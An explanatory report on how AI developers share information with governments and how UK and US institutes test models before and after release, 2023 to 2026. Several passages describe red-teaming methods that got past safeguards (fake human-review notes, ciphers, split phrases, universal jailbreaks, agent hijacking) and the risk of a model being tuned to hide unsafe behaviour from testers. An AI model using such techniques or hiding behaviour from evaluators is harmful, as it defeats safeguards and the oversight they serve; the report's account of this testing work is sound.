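The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, and received answers. The act protects the confidentiality of companies' submissions, and there seems to be no public record of how many companies replied or what they wrote. Outsiders can therefore tell that the government received information, but not how much or whether officials found it useful.

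In September 2024 BIS proposed replacing the one-off survey with quarterly reports on what companies had done in the past quarter and what they planned for the next six months. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) explains that BIS would then have sent each company questions, with 30 days to answer and 7 days for any follow-up. BIS could have asked about topics beyond those in the order, and a company that refused to answer would have risked civil or criminal penalties.

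Anthropic and OpenAI asked for changes to the reporting duty but did not oppose the duty itself. Bullock finds this unsurprising because they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. A duty on every developer may also have suited them because no rival could gain by withholding information. Anthropic asked for two reports a year instead of four, more time to answer and secure handling of the replies. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. The main objections came from outside the industry. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the government should not use an emergency law for this purpose in peacetime.

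President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule. This ended the enforceable duty to report training runs and computing clusters, and the quarterly reports never began. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the repeal did not undo the voluntary commitments. Nobody could enforce those commitments, however.

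### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. All five frontier developers signed, as did firms from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. (Some had already promised governments access to models before release, at Britain's Bletchley Park summit six months earlier.)

The signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them. They would also publish a safety framework covering these commitments by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Because the framework was a public document with a deadline, anyone could check whether a company had delivered it.

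The promise to inform governments was weaker. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, lets companies withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Companies should still share more detail with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", but again only "as appropriate", which each company decides for itself.

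"Home government" means the government of the country where a company is headquartered. Britain helped to broker the commitments, but it is not the home government of any of the five frontier developers, because even Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. A developer may treat UK AISI as a trusted actor but doesn't have to. A separate clause calls for companies to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. A company may exclude governments under this clause if it says so.

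Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what the sharing clause could mean in practice. Before a large training run, a company could tell its government:

- the expected dates and training compute
- what the training data contains, such as biological sequences
- how capable it expects the model to be, and whether the model might cross a risk threshold
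- where the computers are and how the company protects them
- who will test the model, and how many weeks they will have.

Companies need most of this information for their own planning, so Belfield expects the extra work to be small compared with the training run. Officials could also check the answers against each other, because the dataset size, compute and length of the run should roughly match the predicted capability. A mismatch would give officials a reason to ask questions.

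Companies have reasons to object, since training dates and compute could reveal to rivals a model's release date or costs, and a description of the data might help copyright holders sue. Belfield proposes giving governments the sensitive details in confidence and weighing the commercial harm of publishing the rest against the public benefit. Much of the list resembles what Executive Order 14110 required. After Trump revoked the order, the Seoul clause still covered such information, but companies could choose whether to share it.

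The record on safety frameworks is mixed. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that four more companies joined the original 16 and that twelve companies had published frameworks. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that the Chinese developer Z.ai still had none in June 2026 and urged France's Mistral to publish a full one. Both companies signed in Seoul, Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai, and both were more than a year late.

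The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger thresholds. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, so not every revision breaks the promise. But dropping a pledge to pause is harder to reconcile with the commitment not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks. Governments also lose a warning sign when a company makes its thresholds vaguer. The institute recommended that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one.

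### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. Companies did not sign the code, unlike the White House commitments, but since February 2025 they have been able to describe their practices in a standard questionnaire. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, publishes the answers. The questionnaire's topics include risk management, incident reporting and information sharing.

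Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, promised to take part when the OECD launched its reporting framework for the G7 Hiroshima AI code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in the first round and 35 in the second. OpenAI, Anthropic and apparently Google reported in both rounds, which makes six reports from frontier developers. Meta and xAI reported in neither. The other reports include two from a Korean preparatory school and one from the Paris public transport operator.

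The second round used a simpler questionnaire, meant to attract smaller organisations. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it when it came out in May, according to the OECD (2026), but fewer than half of them were on the list six months later, with Amazon and Mistral among those missing. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

In the first round of reports, many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating risks, such as adversarial testing and AI tools, according to the OECD's summary in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. The OECD does not verify these descriptions. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university observatory, recommended changes to make the reports easier to compare and to show what companies had done rather than what they intended to do.

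Reporting may still improve a company's own practices. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that participants found reporting had internal benefits. But the OECD publishes every answer in full and tells organisations to leave out confidential material, so governments learn nothing from the reports that rivals and the public can't also read.

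### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed audit of the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text, and scored all 16 signatories using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-question pairs, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A score of zero meant that the team had found no adequate evidence of compliance, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise.

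The average company scored 53%. The table shows the six highest scorers and Apple, which came last.

| Company | All commitments | Information sharing | Public reports | Red-teaming | Security of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 75% | 86% | 67% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 75% | 71% | 33% | 67% |
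| Amazon | 67% | 75% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 75% | 71% | 67% | 0% |
| Apple | 13% | 25% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 53% | 64% | 35% | 23% |

The paper also gives an average score of 17% for the security of model weights. Both averages are low, and they differ because Palantir gets zero in the text but full marks in the detailed scores.

The 53% average for information sharing needs more careful reading because it combines scores on four very different questions. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum, since all belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Nine got credit for sharing with other companies, and seven for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with a government, because they had signed memoranda letting the US institute examine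 their models.

Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting and gave no further credit for it. Their reading seems right, because a separate commitment already covered public reports, though the text was vague enough for Meta to read it differently.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Companies got credit for membership on one or two of the 30 questions, but that credit was worth at most 7 percentage points, so it explains little of the gap. The members were mostly large developers whose business fitted the commitments better than Palantir's or Adobe's.

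MIT Technology Review had earlier reached a similar result. A year after the first commitments, its reporter Melissa Heikkilä contacted the seven original signatories, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the article, she found progress on red-teaming and on watermarks for AI-generated content, but less evidence of information sharing.

Other audits measure openness in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tended to publish results on capabilities and risks but gave few details of their methods or of outside testers' involvement. Changes in the companies or questions covered can partly explain a fall like this, so it doesn't show that every developer became more secretive. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle. The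 researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The three leading companies all did best on information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D. The institute praised Anthropic for publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and its description of how the models should behave. These documents help users and researchers, but they don't show what Anthropic told officials in private.

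The grades also depend on whether a company cooperates. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire, which let them supply unpublished evidence. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their weights openly, even though customers can then examine the models and add their own safety controls. This is a reasonable complaint about an overall safety grade but a less convincing one about information sharing, because open weights don't reveal what tests a developer ran before release.

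### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, also called a system card. On 3 April, after Google had opened the model to all its free users, a Google executive said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model went into full production. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the missing card went against Google's promises to the White House and in Seoul. According to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the activist group PauseAI, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about UK AISI's part in the testing.

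Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. On 28 April it added a 17-page document on specific tests, TIME reported. The tests showed that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, but not yet to a dangerous level. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

On 29 August 2025, 60 British legislators accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" in an open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). They came from the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and three more signed later. The signatories demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each release, with dates.

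Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. It named three of the others to TIME and said that UK AISI had received the model only after the March release. UK AISI therefore had no chance to find problems before the public could use the model.

Google could argue that the timing of its report did not break the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for a report on an individual model, require outside tests only "as appropriate" and do not define deployment. Its case was weaker on the promise to explain how governments take part in assessing risks. It gave that explanation five months after the release, and only after journalists and legislators had pressed for it. PauseAI makes a similar distinction, calling the late report a breach of the commitments' spirit and the missing explanation an explicit violation.

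Other developers had comparable lapses. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many tests. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 more than a month after its July release, according to TIME. PauseAI UK's director said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby in London.

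### Private sharing and public proof

The Gemini case shows how an audit of public documents can miss information sharing. Between April and late August 2025, Google's published reports on the model contained no sign that UK AISI had received it. An auditor would have scored that as no sharing with the British government, although some had taken place. Wang and colleagues' method can also score companies too high. OpenAI and Anthropic got full credit for signing agreements with the US institute, regardless of what they later delivered. Companies also scored well on marking AI-generated audio and images partly because many of them make neither.

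The companies have a fair defence, much of which Wang and colleagues set out themselves. Apart from the public reports, no company promised the White House that it would publish proof of what it had done. Publishing details of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. A company may also lack the authority to reveal what it has given a government.

Critics answer that a company can confirm that it shared something, and when, without revealing the contents. The British legislators asked Google for names and dates, which would not reveal a model's weights or test results. Wang and colleagues point to a web page where Anthropic lists its promises beside its actions, and they think other developers could do the same. At least one company had published enough to earn credit on each of their questions about protecting model weights, so they doubt that companies need to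 keep as much secret as they do.

Bullock objects that voluntary commitments oblige companies to share only what they want, when they want. Better proof would not remove this objection, because a developer could publish a complete and accurate list of everything it had sent to officials without having sent the test result they most needed.

The governments that received the information could settle some of these questions by publishing a yearly count of the models each company provided, with the dates of access and public release. This would show whether officials got the models in time. It would not require disclosing trade secrets, but it could embarrass a company whose goodwill a testing institute depends on.

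## Government testing of models before release, 2023 to May 2026

The goodwill that testing institutes depend on dates from May 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Each agreed to let a British task force test new models before release. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Britain was the first country to reach such an agreement. Sunak announced it in June as "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Officials had negotiated that wording with the companies, but nobody had yet worked out what "access" would mean.

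### The access that Britain negotiated

British officials first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and giving the weights to one government would make it harder to refuse others. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They also decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than winning the argument, because the companies could withdraw the access the programme relied on.

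Testing on a company's own servers also created a risk that employees could watch the tests and the company could adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour from the testers. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the government's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Testers could ask about a harmless virus instead. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, reasoned that a model able to give detailed advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. This is a sensible way to measure general skill in biology, but it can't show whether a model knows a particular secret.

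The Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 extended the promise to more companies but did not make it more binding. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists all five frontier developers among the participants who "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. It calls for tests before and after release, but it sets no timetable and doesn't oblige any company to provide a model. It expects governments mainly to test models "developed within their countries", and most of the leading models came from the United States. Governments planned to share results with countries where companies would deploy a model, so Britain might still receive the results of American tests.

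The UK government presented pre-release government testing as a move away from companies alone deciding whether their models were safe. That was the aim, but each company still decided whether a test took place.

### The missing models of spring 2024

In February 2024, people close to the companies told the Financial Times that no law required the companies to change or delay a product because of UK AISI's tests. They also urged the institute to work faster, according to China Daily's account of the report. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had agreed to government testing before release and that UK AISI was "putting that into practice". A government spokesperson said testing was already under way.

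According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Politico then reported that only Google DeepMind had shared models with UK AISI before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without pre-release testing by UK AISI. Its co-founder Jack Clark replied that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice.

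UK AISI gave a more hopeful account in May 2024, saying it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. It would not name the models it had tested or their developers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The model tested before deployment was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME's sources later said the institute had examined that model before its launch, and two of them said it had found no significant new risks.

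Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs found UK AISI had been unable to get access to some models, and asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. The MPs considered such a refusal a breach of the Bletchley agreement. The published statement is too vague to settle whether they were right, but the public would have learned from a list of names which companies were taking part.

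Some companies later made individual agreements with UK AISI. OpenAI reached one in June 2024, according to Dataconomy (2024). By 2026, CEPA, a Washington think tank, also listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as having agreements. TIME counted 16 models that the institute had tested by January 2025, at least three of them before release. The institute may have tested most of the others only after release.

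### How a test works

The United States made its first agreements on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) would receive major new models before and after release. US AISI planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

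UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) explains that the institute can't test everything, so it selects models by their estimated risk, using training compute and how accessible the model will be. To test a model before release, an institute also needs the developer to disclose that the model is nearly ready and to agree to the test.

The developer then provides access, usually by letting the institute's software send requests to the model. In many tests the model works as an agent. The software sends it a task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far, and the model proposes an action, such as a command to type. The software carries out the command on an isolated virtual computer and adds the result to the next request. This continues until the model completes the task or reaches a limit. In US AISI's hacking tests of o1, the model had ten attempts at each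 challenge and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. To succeed, it had to find a hidden string of text called a flag, which software could check automatically.

Testers can learn a lot about a model's behaviour this way, but little about how the company made it. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their best models.

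Testers measure a model's abilities using a version with reduced safeguards, but to test how hard the safeguards are to get past, they need them switched on, preferably in the form that customers will face. The Claude test covered both abilities and safeguards, but the o1 test covered only abilities. OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for release and had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

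Both joint reports describe the time allowed only as "a limited period of access". UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives a better idea of how long the work takes. It describes three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result at one tier leads to a more thorough test at the next.

| Tier | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and a report |
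| Standard | Manual work to bring out the model's abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some probing by experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, and sometimes studies of whether the model helps people perform harmful tasks | Several weeks |

UK AISI calls these tiers an ideal that it is still working towards. If a light test misses a dangerous ability, nobody orders the longer test that would have found it. A developer that gives testers a week has in effect ruled out the third tier, whatever the results of the first.

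During the window, staff try the model on practice tasks to find and correct faults in their own set-up that may be holding it back, then run the full set. With o1, some faults remained, so the testers returned to the practice tasks and then ran the full set again. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) point out that ordinary users have much longer to learn how to get the most from a model and will probably find techniques that the testers missed.

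The institutes gave both companies their initial findings before release, but did not publish the results for Claude until 19 November, four weeks after the model came out. UK AISI publishes only part of what it finds and keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests. UK AISI withheld its biology results for both models, while US AISI published its own.

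The company alone decides whether to delay a release because of the findings. UK AISI disclaims responsibility for release decisions and has written that its tests are not "government safety certificates". Both joint reports carry a warning that the results don't indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. An institute that found something alarming could tell the company, alert ministers or publish a warning, but it couldn't order the company to delay the release.

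This caution has a scientific reason as well as a legal one. Irving told TIME that tests can identify dangers but can't confidently rule them out. A government that wanted to approve models before release would therefore have to decide how much to trust a test that found no dangers.

### What the joint tests found

The table compares some of the two models' scores with those of the best other model in each test. Those other models were already on sale.

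| Model | Test | Score | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hacking tasks at apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |
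| o1 | 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | Hacking tasks at technical non-expert level (UK) | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | Hacking tasks at apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 46% |

An apprentice here means somebody with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. In the machine-learning test, 0% means that the model being worked on did not improve and 100% means that it improved as much as humans had ever managed. (For o1's apprentice score, the table uses the detailed results. A summary in the same report gives 46%.)

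Many of these differences are small. Each of the 40 public challenges is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Claude trailed the best comparison model by a single challenge. UK AISI recorded 36% for the upgraded Claude at apprentice level in the first test and 46% in the second, so a ten-point gap may come from the set-up or the scoring as much as from the model. o1 showed the clearest advance. It solved every public challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had solved.

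In biology, Claude scored well below human experts on most kinds of research question. But when US AISI gave it specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, a result that testing the model alone would not have shown. US AISI also drew on other agencies. Hacking specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of o1's attempts at hacking challenges and assessed how realistic the challenges were and where the model was strong or weak.

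The safeguard results were worse for Anthropic. In most cases, publicly known jailbreaks, inputs designed to get a model to answer forbidden requests, defeated the version of Claude's safeguards that US AISI tested. UK AISI found that testers could routinely get past them. The institutes' summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses and that developers have further ways to prevent misuse. Anthropic learned of the findings before it released the model. A few months later, TIME observed that UK AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings.

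### What OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

On 12 September 2025, both companies published accounts of their work with the institutes, which provided evidence that testing had changed products. By then the US institute had become CAISI.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken over the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent itself, and the sequence worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

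This was a clear success for testing after release. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked and attacked it only after the launch. Customers were exposed to the flaws in the meantime, although OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that anyone exploited them.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025, before the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It concerned safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers:

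- prototypes of its safeguard systems
- models without some of their refusals
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- the ability to switch off some protections and test the rest separately.

The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tested it again. The process produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change its products, others to change how it enforced its rules or to retrain the filters.

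CEPA later described these as weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and wrote that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI itself gives several examples of fixes but does not claim that all of them came before the launch. It also says the testers had help that a real attacker would lack, such as OpenAI turning off the system that bans suspicious accounts. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Developing a universal jailbreak, which works on many different forbidden requests, now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably ban the attacker first.

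Anthropic gave the institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could fool early versions by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request, a weakness Anthropic then patched. Testers also hid requests in ciphers and split dangerous phrases into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak disguised whole conversations so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the general weakness instead of blocking that one attack.

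Deep access helped the testers. Anthropic supplied models with protections ranging from none to full, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. They could also see the scores the filters gave each attempt, which showed whether an attack was getting closer to working. Anthropic and the testers were in contact daily at critical times.

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to include in their accounts, and they had an incentive to describe problems they had already solved. But the institutes backed both accounts. NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements", and UK AISI directed readers to both posts. The fixes also suggest why the companies take part. A company that shared an indicator in the previous decade's cybersecurity schemes mostly helped others, but a developer that opens its safeguards to government testers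 gets free expert help with its own product. This gives OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to share their weaknesses with an institute even if no other company does.

### UK AISI's tests in 2026

By May 2026 UK AISI had about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, according to The New York Times. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, soon enough to affect a public debate.

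UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish the attack. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

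UK AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once somebody had given it a way in, but not whether it could get past a well-protected company's defenses. The model also failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial system, because it got stuck in the office computers and never reached the industrial controls.

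Later tests showed how quickly such findings go out of date. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tasks within a month of the Mythos announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In mid-May, five weeks after the April result, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It did better than in April, finishing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

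An institute that runs the same tests on several companies' models can also measure how fast the models' abilities are improving. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. No developer could have made this comparison as early, because rivals don't normally let each other test unreleased models.

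In its test of GPT-5.5, UK AISI also found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks carried out by an agent. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The New York Times reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

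### Testing Chinese models without consent

CAISI needed no agreement to test several leading Chinese models, because their developers had published the weights, which anyone with suitable computers could download and run. For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI evaluated it the same month.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows how much control a government has when it runs a model itself. CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check that the model was working properly. It then ran nine benchmarks in five fields, including a private software test it had built. It had fixed the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't select the ones that made the model look weak.

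To combine the results, CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. Each model i gets an ability score θᵢ and each task j a difficulty score δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converted the results to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or roughly 12. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

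CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had put V4 level with models only two months old. This is some of the best evidence that governments should not rely on a developer's published scores. However, outsiders can't fully repeat CAISI's work, because some of its benchmarks are private.

The drawback of testing open-weight models is that a government can't start until everyone else can get the model, so it can't ask for a repair before release. It also can't tell from the weights which other versions the developer kept for itself. Testing an unreleased American model gives officials time to act, but it requires the company's consent. With Chinese open-weight models, CAISI could choose when to test after release, how deeply to test, and whether to publish the results.

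### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identifies the earlier agreements as the 2024 ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the five frontier developers, only Meta had no announced agreement. The same day, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

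NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where an official with the right clearance could ask a model about an actual weapon instead of a harmless substitute. The British arrangement of 2023 avoided classified testing by keeping classified information out of the models.

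Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS, the interagency taskforce that CAISI chairs. The taskforce covers nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons, cybersecurity, and critical infrastructure. NIST lists ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories among the taskforce's founding participants, which gives CAISI access to weapons specialists that a small testing office could not employ itself.

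CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of leading models that companies had not released. That is a lot for an office with a budget of about $10 million. But the total can't be read as 40 tests before release, because the agreements also cover models already on the market. The announcement doesn't include the models' names, how long CAISI had access to them, or how often a company changed something as a result.

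The first agreements, in 2024, concerned safety risks and ways to reduce them. The new announcement also aims to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". A developer may be glad to help its government understand foreign rivals, but it might hesitate if officials used the same tests to compare it with American rivals.

### A rich flow that companies control

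The case for these arrangements rests on the access testers received. OpenAI gave UK AISI a model without safeguards, a prototype filter and the private reasoning of a monitoring system, none of which a system card includes. Testers can check a company's statements by using the model, which officials who only read reports cannot do. They can also draw on government knowledge of weapons and hackers. No other voluntary arrangement has given governments as much detail about the strongest models or led to as many documented repairs.

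A legal duty might not have produced the same quality of access. Much of the value came from weekly meetings, quick answers and special versions that OpenAI engineers built for the testers. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it could not easily require its engineers to be helpful. OpenAI also argues that ongoing work finds more weaknesses than a single test before launch, and its record supports this, since testers found many of them over months of repeated attacks.

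Critics can point out that companies still chose whether to give governments access before release. Anthropic released Claude 3 without giving UK AISI access first, and Google provided Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its launch. The 2025 collaboration did not guarantee later access either. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had launched the model without a British test beforehand. Unlike officials, the public usually can't see which models the government has not received.

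Companies also influence the result through timing. UK AISI would prefer to test during training, after major updates and whenever outsiders discover a new way to increase a model's abilities. A test just before launch misses all of these. By then the company has also prepared its marketing and promised customers a product, so even a voluntary delay is expensive. Companies also decide how much access to give, as UK AISI found when it asked for model weights in 2023.

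Some of the testing was shallow because of the institutes' own limits. In early 2025, UK AISI lacked the equipment and expertise to study a leading model's weights, even if a company had provided them. More access would also not help an institute that couldn't recruit people to use it. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

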